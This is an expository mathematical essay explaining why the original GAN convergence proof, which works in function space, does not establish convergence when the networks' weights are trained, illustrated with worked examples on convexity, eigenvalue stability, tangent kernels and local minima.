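# Why convergence proofs for GANs in function space do not cover the training of neural networks

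## GANs, and the difference between changing a function and changing its weights

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method in which two neural networks train against each other so that one learns to produce new samples that resemble real data, such as photographs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. The generator G turns a vector of random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and estimates the probability that x came from the data rather than the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two sources apart, and adjusts the generator to produce samples that the discriminator scores as real.

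The 2014 paper also proved that, under ideal conditions, the distribution of generated samples converges to that of the data. The proof works in function space, where it changes the probability density of the samples, p_g, directly at every point and lets the discriminator reach its best response at each step. Actual training works in parameter space. It adjusts the weights of two networks a little at a time, without waiting for the discriminator to reach its best response, and each adjustment changes a network's output at many inputs at once. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this difference straight after the proof, and pointed to how well neural networks perform in practice without such guarantees.

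The gap still matters to people who train these systems. Many current image generators are diffusion models, which are slow because they build up a picture by removing noise over many steps. Adversarial training is a common way to reduce the process to one or a few steps, and the survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists a family of image and video generators made this way. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) uses the same adversarial objective as the 2014 paper. Convergence is still a problem. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a one-step generator with only an adversarial loss. Image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse, until they began redrawing a random transformation inside the discriminator at regular intervals.

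### The value function and the 2014 algorithm

Write θ for the generator's weights and φ for the discriminator's. The two networks compete over one number, the value function:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real data and the second is over random noise. V is high when D gives real samples a probability near 1 and generated ones a probability near 0, so the discriminator maximises V and the generator minimises it. With a perfect discriminator, V would reach its maximum of 0. With one that always outputs ½, V is 2 log ½, about −1.39.

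In each round, the 2014 algorithm first draws a minibatch of m noise vectors and m data points, computes the average gradient of V over them with respect to φ, and moves φ a small step up that gradient. It does this k times. Then it draws m fresh noise vectors and moves θ one small step down the gradient of the second term of V, the only term that contains θ. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the choice that takes the least computation, with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would have taken too much computation and, on a finite data set, would have led it to overfit. They hoped that D would stay near its optimum as long as G changed slowly enough.

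They also suggested a change to the generator's objective. Early in training, the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, and log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat. If D gives a fake a probability of 0.01, the gradient of that expression with respect to the raw score (the number that D converts into a probability) has size 0.01, while the gradient of log D(G(z)) has size 0.99. So in practice the generator often maximises log D(G(z)) instead, as in ROAD. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, described the choice as heuristic. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, noted that both versions have the same linear behaviour near an equilibrium, so the change matters less for the theory there.

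### What convexity buys in a game

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a descent method cannot get stuck at a suboptimal one. A function is concave if its negative is convex. A game is convex-concave if its value is convex in the minimiser's variable and concave in the maximiser's, with the other player's variable held fixed in each case.

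In function space, the GAN is a convex-concave game. With D fixed, V is linear in the density p_g, and therefore convex. With p_g fixed, each point x contributes to V the term p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)), which is concave in D(x). This does not establish that V is convex or concave in the network weights θ and φ.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by moving alone. For weights θ⋆ and φ⋆ this means

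V(θ⋆, φ) ≤ V(θ⋆, φ⋆) ≤ V(θ, φ⋆)

for every θ and φ, or, for a local equilibrium, for every nearby θ and φ. Some writers, Nagarajan and Kolter among them, use the word in the sense of dynamical systems, for any point where both gradients vanish. Such a rest point need not be an equilibrium of the game, since a gradient also vanishes where a player sits at the worst point of its own payoff.

The usual way to look for an equilibrium is gradient descent-ascent (GDA): θ moves down the gradient of V and φ moves up it. In the simultaneous version both players compute their gradients at the old weights. In the alternating version the second player already sees the first player's new weights, as in the 2014 algorithm. If the step size shrinks towards zero, both versions with one step each turn into the gradient flow, a pair of differential equations:

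dθ/dt = −∂V/∂θ,  dφ/dt = ∂V/∂φ

Minimising a single cost has a built-in measure of progress, because the cost goes down. A game lacks one. As Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, pointed out, a step that lowers one player's cost can raise the other's. In a convex-concave game a substitute exists, namely the distance to the equilibrium. Let R be half the squared distance from (θ, φ) to (θ⋆, φ⋆). Along the gradient flow,

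dR/dt = −(θ − θ⋆)·∂V/∂θ + (φ − φ⋆)·∂V/∂φ

Convexity in θ makes the first term at most V(θ⋆, φ) − V(θ, φ). Concavity in φ makes the second at most V(θ, φ) − V(θ, φ⋆). Their sum is at most V(θ⋆, φ) − V(θ, φ⋆), which is zero or negative by the definition of equilibrium. So the players never get further from the equilibrium, wherever they start.

In a convex-concave game, gradient flow never moves further from the equilibrium, but it may not reach it. If V is strictly convex in θ and strictly concave in φ, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks to zero. If V is linear in each, the distance may not shrink at all. In the game V = xy, an example from Goodfellow's tutorial, the flow circles the equilibrium at a constant radius. Nagarajan and Kolter's remark that gradient methods converge on convex-concave games is therefore too strong, but their main point, that real GANs are not convex-concave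 in their weights, still holds. Nine years later, the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise reports strong theory for convex-concave games and possible cycling for neural ones.

### The eigenvalue test

Without convexity the distance argument fails, and most of the theory retreats to a smaller question: if training starts close to an equilibrium, does it get there? Stack both players' weights into one vector w and write the flow as dw/dt = v(w). Close to the equilibrium, a small deviation δ obeys approximately

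dδ/dt = Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of v at the equilibrium. The solutions of this linear equation grow or shrink like e^(λt), with λ an eigenvalue of J. If λ = a + ib, the real part a sets the rate of growth or decay and the imaginary part b sets the speed of rotation.

If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all trajectories that start near enough to the equilibrium converge to it exponentially. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable. If the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, the linearised system rotates forever. For V = xy, the eigenvalues are ±i and the full system also circles forever. In general, though, the outcome in the imaginary case depends on the terms that the linear approximation drops. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) lists the possibilities: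 the full system may converge, diverge or do neither, and if it converges, it will generally do so slowly.

Rotation is peculiar to games. When one network minimises one cost, J is minus the matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. In a game the two blocks of J that couple the players have opposite signs, and complex eigenvalues can appear. They also restrict the step size. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, treated simultaneous GDA as Euler's method for the flow and showed that it converges locally only if the step size h satisfies

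h < 2|a| / (a² + b²)

for every eigenvalue a + ib. For λ = −1 any step below 2 will do. For λ = −0.01 ± i the limit is about 0.02. A flow can thus pass the test while training with ordinary steps spirals outwards.

Researchers still rely on the test. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) applies it to a model with just three variables, where the eigenvalues are the roots of a cubic. The test applies only near an equilibrium, which can matter in practice. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues used a loss that scores each generated sample against a real one, added a penalty on the discriminator's slope at real images, and proved that, under suitable assumptions, all eigenvalues then have negative real parts. But when they trained small networks this way on StackedMNIST, a data set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, training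 diverged early, and no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. With a second penalty, on the slope at generated images, training was stable and the generator covered all 1,000 kinds. The divergence does not contradict the theorem, because the weights early in training were probably far from the equilibrium it describes.

### How a step in the weights moves a function

Take one network f with weights w, and a cost that is the average, over inputs x′, of some loss on the output f(x′). Let g(x′) be the derivative of that loss with respect to f(x′). This is the functional gradient: it tells how the output at x′ ought to change, without regard to any other input. Gradient flow in function space would simply set df(x)/dt = −g(x). Gradient flow in the weights does something else, by the chain rule:

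dw/dt = −E[g(x′) ∂f(x′)/∂w]

df(x)/dt = ∂f(x)/∂w · dw/dt = −E[K(x, x′) g(x′)],  where K(x, x′) = ∂f(x)/∂w · ∂f(x′)/∂w

The matrix K is the tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and worked out its behaviour in wide networks, and *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) uses the same short derivation for a different training problem. The output at x moves by a weighted average of the corrections at all the training inputs, and the network's architecture and current state determine the weights in that average. Function space is the special case in which the correction at each input changes only the output at that input.

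The simplest example is f(x) = wx, which has a single weight. Here ∂f(x)/∂w = x, so K(x, x′) = xx′. Suppose w = 0, and the targets are 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. A step that raises w to 1 corrects f(1), but it also moves f(2) twice as far, from 0 to 2, so the output at x = 2, which was correct, is now wrong.

Training on both targets at once, with squared error, shows a second effect. The weight converges to w = 1/5, where the outputs are 0.2 and 0.4. The functional gradient there is (−0.8, 0.4), so in function space both outputs would keep moving towards their targets. But the gradient with respect to w is −0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 0. Training therefore stops at a point that does not minimize the cost over functions, because no change in w can produce the change in outputs that gradient descent in function space would make.

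The cost in this example is still convex in w, since f is linear in w, but adding a second weight can make it non-convex. Let f(x) = uwx, with weights u and w, and let the cost be (f(1) − 1)². The cost is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so it is not convex in the weights. The tangent kernel is now (u² + w²)xx′, which changes during training. It vanishes at (0, 0), so gradient flow that starts there never moves. Jacot and colleagues note that a cost can be convex in the function and still highly non-convex in the weights. They also show that, with one network and a convex cost, training still leads to the global minimum if the kernel stays positive definite, meaning that it never turns a non-zero functional gradient into no movement.

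For a discriminator, f is D or its raw score, and the signs flip because D is trained to increase V. A step that lowers the score of a generated face will usually shift the scores of real faces too. The generator is further removed from the proof, because its weights change the density p_g only by moving the samples that make it up, while the proof changes p_g directly. Huang and colleagues trace both non-convergence and the loss of variety in generated samples to this difference. The derivative of V with respect to p_g(x) is log(1 − D(x)), so the function-space update at x depends on the discriminator's score there, and probability can vanish from one place and reappear far away. Samples, however, can only move gradually from where they are. The gradient that moves a sample depends on the slope of D at its current position, so where D is flat the gradient is zero, however low the sample's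 score.

Goodfellow wrote in the 2016 tutorial that the convexity on which the 2014 proof depends does not carry over to weights, and that no theoretical argument at the time showed whether GAN training should converge. Since then, the problem has narrowed to which steps of a proof about functions still hold when only the weights can change.

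## The 2014 convergence proof, line by line

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for convergence in three parts. Proposition 1 gives the best discriminator for a given generator. Theorem 1 identifies the quantity the generator minimises against that discriminator. Proposition 2 states that p_g converges to p_data. The first two have short, complete proofs. The proof of Proposition 2 is closer to a sketch, and the procedure the proposition describes differs from the paper's algorithm.

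### Proposition 1: the optimal discriminator

Fix the generator. Since G(z) has density p_g, the average over noise in V is also an average over generated samples, and V becomes a single integral:

V = ∫ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

In function space, D(x) can take any value between 0 and 1 at each x without affecting any other x. Maximising the integral therefore means maximising the bracket separately at every point. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for D(x). The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which vanishes at y = a/(a + b). The expression is concave in y, so this is its maximum, and the optimal discriminator is

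D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose there are only two possible samples, A and B. They are equally common in the data, but the generator produces A 90% of the time. Then D*(A) = 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.36 and D*(B) = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83.

The formula leaves D* undetermined wherever both densities are zero. Goodfellow and colleagues say the discriminator does not need to be defined there, and leaving it undefined is harmless as long as the generator changes p_g directly. But a real generator moves its samples along the gradient of D, and at the edge of the region where samples lie, that gradient depends on the values of D just outside the region.

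### Theorem 1: what the generator minimises

Putting D* into V leaves a quantity that depends only on p_g:

C(p_g) = E_data[log(p_data / (p_data + p_g))] + E_g[log(p_g / (p_data + p_g))]

Here E_data and E_g are averages over real and generated samples. Let m = (p_data + p_g)/2 be the even mixture of the two densities. The fractions are then ½ · p_data/m and ½ · p_g/m. Each factor of ½ contributes −log 2, and the rest is a pair of Kullback–Leibler divergences. The divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) under p, and it is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between p_data and p_g is the mean of KL(p_data‖m) and KL(p_g‖m), so

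C(p_g) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p_data, p_g)

The JSD is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so C has a single global minimum, −log 4 ≈ −1.39, at p_g = p_data, where D* is ½ everywhere. The JSD is at most log 2, so C is at most 0, the value it takes when the real and generated distributions do not overlap. In the example with A and B, the JSD is about 0.10 and C is about −1.18.

Getting C close to its minimum also brings p_g close to p_data. Huang and Zhang (2022), in *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, point out that the JSD tends to zero if and only if the total variation distance does. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

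### Proposition 2: the subgradient step

According to Proposition 2, p_g converges to p_data if G and D have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update of p_g improves C. Taken literally, the last condition is too weak to guarantee convergence. Updates could improve C by 0.01, then 0.005, then 0.0025 and so on, and the total improvement would never exceed 0.02. The proof itself uses gradient steps rather than arbitrary updates that improve C.

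The proof starts from the fact that V is linear in p_g when D is fixed. C(p_g) is the maximum of V over all discriminators, so it is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The subgradient step shows that gradient descent on C does not require the derivative of D*, even though D* changes whenever p_g does.

A subgradient of a function f at x is a vector g for which

f(y) ≥ f(x) + g·(y − x) for every y

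In other words, a line through the graph at x with slope g never rises above the graph. If f is convex and differentiable at x, the gradient is the only subgradient. Now let f be the maximum of convex functions f_α, let f_β be one that attains the maximum at x, and let g be a subgradient of f_β at x. Then

f(y) ≥ f_β(y) ≥ f_β(x) + g·(y − x) = f(x) + g·(y − x)

The first inequality holds because f is the pointwise supremum of the family, and the second because g is a subgradient of f_β at x. The equality holds because f_β attains the supremum at x. So g is also a subgradient of f at x. In his Stanford lecture slides *Subgradients*, Boyd calls this the "weak rule for pointwise supremum".

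For the GAN, f is C, the index α is the discriminator, and β is D*. We can therefore differentiate V for the generator while holding D* fixed, and the derivative with respect to p_g(x) is log(1 − D*(x)). In the example this is −0.44 at A and −1.79 at B, so moving probability from A to B lowers C, initially by 1.35 per unit of probability moved. Only the equality in the chain requires an optimal discriminator, and most of the later difficulties come from that step.

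The proof then ends in one sentence: C is convex with a unique minimum, so p_g converges "with sufficiently small updates". How small is a question for optimisation theory. Boyd and Mutapcic (2008), in *Subgradient Methods*, stress that a subgradient step can raise the function's value, and that the useful measure of progress is the distance to the minimum x⋆. With step size α,

‖x_new − x⋆‖² ≤ ‖x − x⋆‖² − 2α(f(x) − f(x⋆)) + α²‖g‖²

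The middle term moves the point closer to the minimum, and the last term can move it away. If ‖g‖ is at most L, a constant step size α brings the best value found to within L²α/2 of the minimum in the limit. If the step sizes shrink towards zero but their sum is infinite, the best value converges to the minimum. If f is differentiable, a small enough constant step size also achieves this.

C is differentiable as long as p_g is positive everywhere, but its slope is unbounded. Where real data exist and p_g(x) approaches zero, log(1 − D*(x)) goes to minus infinity, so the standard theorem, which requires a bounded slope, does not apply to a generator that misses part of the data. This seems fixable when there are finitely many possible samples, because a descent step still raises p_g(x) where it is too low, and Boyd and Mutapcic mention step rules that work without the bound. For densities over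 a continuous space, there is much more to prove about "sufficiently small updates".

Eight years later, Huang and Zhang gave a full proof for a different kind of update. They wrote that the 2014 theory left open whether an initial density can evolve gradually into p_data. Their flow moves every sample y with velocity ∇D*(y) / (2(1 − D*(y))), where D* is the optimal discriminator at that moment. Assuming that p_data is positive everywhere and satisfies some smoothness conditions, they proved that the JSD never increases along the flow and that p_g converges to p_data in total variation. The strict convexity of the JSD in p_g suggested this result, but they proved it using the partial differential equation for the density.

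They also showed how the 2014 algorithm departs from their flow. The algorithm's generator step is equivalent to moving each generated sample a little way along the flow, treating the new positions as targets, and taking one gradient step on the squared distance between G(z) and its target. The flow would place every sample on its target, but the network takes only one step towards all the targets together, and there may be no setting of its weights that reaches them all.

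### What the assumptions leave out

Enough capacity means that the generator can produce any density and can change its current density in any direction. Convexity concerns straight lines between densities, which a network generally cannot follow. For example, a generator with one weight θ that outputs θ whatever the noise can produce 0 every time or 1 every time. The midpoint of the line between these two densities produces 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which the generator cannot do for any value of θ.

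The proof separately assumes that p_g is updated directly, and without this assumption convergence can fail even when no networks are involved. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) kept the optimal discriminator and allowed it to be any continuous function, but let the generator move a finite number of samples instead of changing a density. Suppose the data are two points, A and B, and both generated samples start at A. The correct answer has one sample at each point, and there are two ways to reach it. The table gives the value of C along each, with Sun and colleagues' figures doubled to match V.

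| Way of reaching B | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift probability from A to B | −0.95 | −1.32 | −1.39 |
| Move one sample from A to B | −0.95 | −0.69 | −1.39 |

Shifting probability from A to B steadily reduces the loss, but a sample moving from A to B has to cross a space with no data, where the discriminator can identify it with certainty. Having both samples at A is therefore a local minimum that gradient descent cannot leave. Sun and colleagues proved that n distinct data points give nⁿ − n! such minima, one for each way of placing the n generated samples on data points so that at least two coincide. That is almost ten billion for n = 10. This does not contradict Huang and Zhang's theorem, in which samples also move, because the data density there is positive everywhere and so there is no empty space to cross.

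Convexity is also lost when weights replace densities, and Nagarajan and Kolter showed that this can happen even when both networks are linear. They also described convex-concavity as a "crucial assumption" of the 2014 proof, which is half right. The subgradient argument in Proposition 2 uses convexity in p_g but not concavity in D, because the discriminator has already been maximised out. Concavity matters once the discriminator takes gradient steps, as it does in the 2014 algorithm.

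Goodfellow and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that using a multilayer perceptron (an ordinary feed-forward network) as the generator "introduces multiple critical points in parameter space". A critical point is one where the gradient vanishes, so the generator could settle somewhere other than the global minimum, a concern that applies to almost every neural network. They did not mention that training might never settle at all. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a dissertation on GAN theory for mathematicians, is more cautious. It restates Proposition 2 as a claim about convexity in p_g only, and adds that the version with neural networks has no counterpart to it.

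### December 2014: the generator lowers only a lower bound

*On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models* (Goodfellow, 2014), by the original paper's lead author, was the first paper to state the gap explicitly. It compared GANs with two older methods, maximum likelihood and noise-contrastive estimation. All three have a guarantee in function space that their only stationary point is the correct distribution. The older methods maximise a single objective. If that objective is smooth and bounded above, training reaches some critical point even without convexity, though perhaps a poor one. The GAN argument relied on convexity both for reaching the correct distribution and for expecting training to converge at all.

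To reach the equilibrium, the generator should lower C, the maximum of V over all discriminators. Instead, it lowers V at the current discriminator, which is a lower bound on C. This bound may fall because C falls, or it may become looser while C stays the same or rises. The discriminator then adjusts, the generator moves again, and Goodfellow concluded that training might oscillate instead of converging.

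The example with A and B shows how this can happen. The generator produces A 90% of the time, and the discriminator is optimal, so V = C = −1.18. With the discriminator then held fixed, the generator minimizes V by moving all its probability to B, where D is higher, and V falls to −2.40. That is far below −1.39, the lowest value C can take, so most of the apparent gain must be slack in the bound. C rises to −0.95, because a generator that produces only B is further from the data than one that produces A 90% of the time.

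This happened in function space, so convexity alone does not prevent it. The culprit was the size of the step. With an optimal discriminator, a small enough step in the direction given by the subgradient lowers C as well as V. With a partly trained discriminator, convexity still gives some protection. Suppose D falls short of the optimum by ε, so that V = C − ε. The equality in the subgradient chain then loses ε, and for every density q

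C(q) ≥ C(p_g) − ε + g·(q − p_g)

Setting q = p_data shows that a small step against g still brings p_g closer to p_data whenever C(p_g) exceeds its minimum by more than ε. In function space, a slightly suboptimal discriminator therefore reduces accuracy only a little. As a function of the weights, C need not be convex, so the second inequality in the chain may not hold and no such bound follows.

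Goodfellow found it surprising that GANs at the time tended to underfit and that none had memorised a rich training set, because backpropagation gives the generator's gradient without the approximations that hamper some other generative models. He considered non-convergence a possible explanation but said he had no positive evidence for it. Li, Mądry and colleagues (2017) later provided some evidence in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*. They proved that a small parametric GAN converges with an optimal discriminator, and found that training often failed when the discriminator took gradient steps instead.

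### Do simultaneous updates converge in function space?

In his 2016 tutorial, two years after his critique, Goodfellow still knew of no theoretical argument that GANs should or should not converge when training updates the weights. Researchers have since found small models in which training fails to converge, and classes of games in which it converges because the objective is convex-concave in the functions the weights define, though not in the weights themselves.

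The tutorial also credited Goodfellow and colleagues with showing in 2014 that *simultaneous* gradient descent converges if the updates take place in function space. But Proposition 2 assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, whereas in simultaneous descent it takes only one small step. The proposition therefore doesn't establish whether simultaneous descent converges, though a small calculation is enough to settle this for one case.

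Let the data consist of n equally likely points. The generator chooses the probabilities p_1, …, p_n directly, and the discriminator chooses its outputs D_1, …, D_n directly. Then

V = Σ [(1/n) log D_i + p_i log(1 − D_i)]

and the equilibrium is p_i = 1/n, D_i = ½. Simultaneous gradient flow is

dp_i/dt = −log(1 − D_i) + c,  dD_i/dt = 1/(nD_i) − p_i/(1 − D_i)

The number c is the same for every i and keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Near the equilibrium, write p_i = 1/n + u_i and D_i = ½ + d_i, with u_i and d_i small. Dropping products of small quantities gives

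−log(1 − D_i) ≈ log 2 + 2d_i

1/(nD_i) ≈ 2/n − 4d_i/n

p_i/(1 − D_i) ≈ 2/n + 4d_i/n + 2u_i

Let d̄ be the average of the d_i. Since the u_i add up to zero, d̄ decays on its own at the rate 8/n. With e_i = d_i − d̄, the remaining equations are

du_i/dt = 2e_i,  de_i/dt = −2u_i − (8/n)e_i

Each point thus has its own two-variable system, with the Jacobian

J = [0, 2; −2, −8/n]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues satisfy −λ(−8/n − λ) + 4 = 0, that is,

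λ² + (8/n)λ + 4 = 0,  so λ = −4/n ± √(16/n² − 4)

The real part is negative for every n, so the flow converges locally. For n = 2, both eigenvalues are −2, and the flow converges quickly without rotating. For n = 100, they are about −0.04 ± 2i, and the trajectory spirals, completing about eight turns while the deviation shrinks by a factor of e.

With finite steps, the spiral takes many steps to converge. The step-size condition from the eigenvalue test becomes h < 2/n for n of 3 or more, which is 0.02 for n = 100. The best choice, h = 1/n, shrinks the deviation by only 0.02% per step, so reducing it by a factor of e takes about 5,000 steps. A faster discriminator helps. If it learns s times as fast as the generator, the equation becomes λ² + (8s/n)λ + 4s = 0, and the rotation disappears once s reaches n²/4, which is 2,500 for n = 100. Proposition 2 corresponds to the extreme case where the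 discriminator finishes learning before the generator moves.

All the damping comes from the discriminator, through the term (8/n)e_i, which is due to the curvature of the logarithms in D_i. The generator contributes none because V is linear in p_g. Cherukuri, Gharesifard and Cortés (2015), in *Saddle-point dynamics*, proved more generally that the flow converges locally if the value is convex-concave near its equilibria and either the convexity or the concavity is strict. The calculation above, however, covers only starting points near the equilibrium and assumes that the generator puts probability only on the data points. At a point with no data, V at the equilibrium does not depend on D, so it is not strictly concave in D there.

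The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) lacks this curvature everywhere. Its discriminator gives each sample an unrestricted score f, and its value is the average score of real samples minus that of generated ones. On the n points,

V = Σ (1/n − p_i) f_i

With g_i equal to f_i minus the average score, the simultaneous flow is

du_i/dt = g_i,  dg_i/dt = −u_i

so λ² + 1 = 0 and λ = ±i. These equations are exact, and u_i² + g_i² never changes. As long as no probability reaches zero, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance forever, in function space and in a convex-concave game. This agrees with a general result of Holding and Lestas (2017), in *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics*. They showed that gradient flow on any convex-concave function with an equilibrium approaches a motion at constant distance from every equilibrium, and that only the mixed second derivatives, which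 couple the players, drive this motion. The WGAN value has no other second derivatives. Speeding up the discriminator only makes the rotation faster and turns the circles into ellipses.

The tutorial's statement therefore agrees with the calculation for the logarithmic value it was about, but it does not extend to function space in general. Proposition 2's procedure does not make this version of the WGAN converge either. Whenever p_g differs from p_data, the discriminator can increase V without limit by scaling up its scores, so no optimal discriminator exists. The actual WGAN avoids this with a Lipschitz constraint, which limits the difference in score between two points in proportion to their distance. However, the constraint does not stop the circling on the n points, because the scores are almost equal close to the equilibrium and small enough orbits satisfy the constraint throughout.

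## A one-dimensional linear GAN: how convexity is lost

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, in which the GAN is no longer convex-concave, uses one-dimensional data. Their discriminator has the raw score s(x) = ax + b, and their generator scales and shifts its noise, G(z) = cz + d. They write the value function in a form that covers several GANs at once:

V = E[f(s(x))] + E[f(−s(G(z)))]

Here f is a concave function. The choice f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) gives the value function of 2014, and f(t) = t gives the WGAN's. With the two straight lines put in,

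V = E[f(ax + b)] + E[f(−a(cz + d) − b)]

With c and d fixed, both arguments of f are linear in a and b. A concave function of a linear expression is concave, so V is concave in the discriminator's weights, as a convex-concave game requires. With a and b fixed, the argument in the second term is linear in c and d, so V is also concave in the generator's weights. But the generator minimises V, so the game requires V to be convex in those weights.

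For the 2014 value function, the second derivative of V with respect to the shift d is −a² times the average of D(1 − D) over generated samples, which is negative whenever a is not zero. The equilibrium is at a = b = 0, with the generated mean equal to the data mean, so V is strictly concave in d at points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. This is the main point of Nagarajan and Kolter's Proposition 3.1, which states that the objective can be concave for both players over a large part of the discriminator's weight space, including regions arbitrarily near the equilibrium.

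A concave function on a whole line has no minimum unless it is constant. If a is positive, the generator can lower V without bound by increasing d unless the discriminator changes. At the equilibrium, V is constant in c and d, which allowed Nagarajan and Kolter to prove local convergence under further conditions. In other settings, *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) uses strict concavity in a generator's shift to rule out any local equilibrium.

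Nagarajan and Kolter wrote that virtually any choice of networks, even linear ones, destroys the convex-concave structure. The linear WGAN is an exception. With f(t) = t, the game above becomes V = a(E[x] − cE[z] − d), which is linear in each player's weights and therefore convex-concave. The WGAN loses this structure only when the score is curved. For the score wx², the generator's term is −wE[G(z)²], which is concave in c and d if w is positive.

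*GANs Training* (Guo and Mounjid, 2021) gives a second small example, in which whether the generator's problem is convex depends on the discriminator's current weights. The data are normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, the noise z is standard normal, and the generator is G(z) = θ₂z + θ₁. The discriminator's raw score is w₃x²/2 + w₂x + w₁. Both networks are expressive enough for the task. The generator reproduces the data at θ = (m, σ), and the discriminator can represent its optimum whenever θ₂ is positive, because the logarithm of the ratio of two normal densities is quadratic.

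V is concave in w for the same reason as before. To test convexity in θ, Guo and Mounjid set θ₂ = 0, so that the generator always outputs θ₁. The second derivative of its term, log(1 − D(θ₁)), is

−w₃D − D(1 − D)(w₃θ₁ + w₂)²

with D evaluated at θ₁. The second part comes from the logarithm and is never positive. The first comes from the bend in the score and is positive if w₃ is negative. For (w₁, w₂, w₃) = (1, 1, 2) the function is concave everywhere. For (1, 1, −2) it is convex when θ₁ lies between about −0.54 and 1.54, and concave outside that range.

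Letting the discriminator reach its optimum does not restore convexity in this example. The generator then minimises C, which is −log 4 plus twice the JSD. C is bounded, and a bounded function on a whole line is convex only if it is constant. The loss of convexity is a mild problem here, though. If θ₂ is already right and the mean is off by δ standard deviations, the JSD is about δ²/8 for small δ and keeps increasing towards log 2 as δ grows. Gradient descent on θ₁ would still move towards m, but slowly when θ₁ is far from it.

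### Mixing densities and moving samples

Both games lose convexity because the generator's weights move the samples. With D fixed, V is linear in the density p_g, however irregular log(1 − D(x)) is as a function of x. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with sin(‖y‖⁸ + 2‖y‖³ + log(‖y‖⁴ + 1)), whose average is still linear in the density. But when the weights change, the samples move, and V rises and falls with the function's values at their new positions.

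With the linear discriminator a = 1, b = 0, the generator's term is −0.313 for a generator that always outputs −1 and −1.313 for one that always outputs +1. Mixing their densities equally gives exactly the average of the two terms, −0.813. Averaging their weights instead gives a generator that always outputs 0, and its term is −0.693, which is above the average.

With an optimal discriminator the contrast is starker. Let half of the data lie at −1 and half at +1.

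| Generator | Output | JSD from the data |
|---|---|---|
| First, d = −1 | always −1 | 0.216 |
| Second, d = +1 | always +1 | 0.216 |
| Average of the two densities | −1 or +1, equally often | 0 |
| Average of the two weights, d = 0 | always 0 | 0.693 |

Because the JSD is convex in p_g, the average of the densities has a JSD of at most 0.216, and here it matches the data perfectly. The generator with the averaged weights has the largest JSD possible, log 2.

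Little changes if we replace each point, in both the data and the generator, with a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The four values stay the same to three decimals, but the divergence is now a smooth function of d, with a valley near −1, another near +1 and a hill between them. The data density is also positive everywhere, so Huang and Zhang's theorem applies, and freely moving samples that start around +1 would eventually spread to both places. However, the theorem gives no rate, and by their formula a sample at +1 would start to move at a speed below 10⁻⁸⁵.

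More capacity does not help, because the problem remains even when the generator can be any function. Suppose the noise and the data are each −1 or +1 with equal probability. The functions G(z) = z and G(z) = −z both reproduce the data distribution exactly, but their average always outputs 0. In general, if the noise is symmetric about zero, G(z) and G(−z) produce the same distribution, but the function halfway between them need not be a good generator. The 2014 proof avoids this problem by working with the generator's distribution p_g, which is the same for both.

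### Descending paths and an erratum

Gradient descent can succeed without convexity if some downhill path always leads to the best solution. Bottou, Arjovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling*, looked for such paths by replacing the straight lines in the definition of convexity with other curves between distributions. They proved that if the cost and the set of distributions a generator can produce are both convex along the same family of curves, then every local minimum is global.

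Mixtures are one such family, and many measures of difference are convex along them. A network can hardly follow a mixture, though. If two distributions lie at least a distance L apart, then as soon as the mixture gives the second a probability of 0.001, the generator's output for one noise vector in a thousand must have jumped by at least L. A generator that changes smoothly with its weights cannot do this. Displacement curves suit networks better because they move each bit of probability gradually along a straight line to its destination. But a cost that is convex along mixtures may have false minima when samples move.

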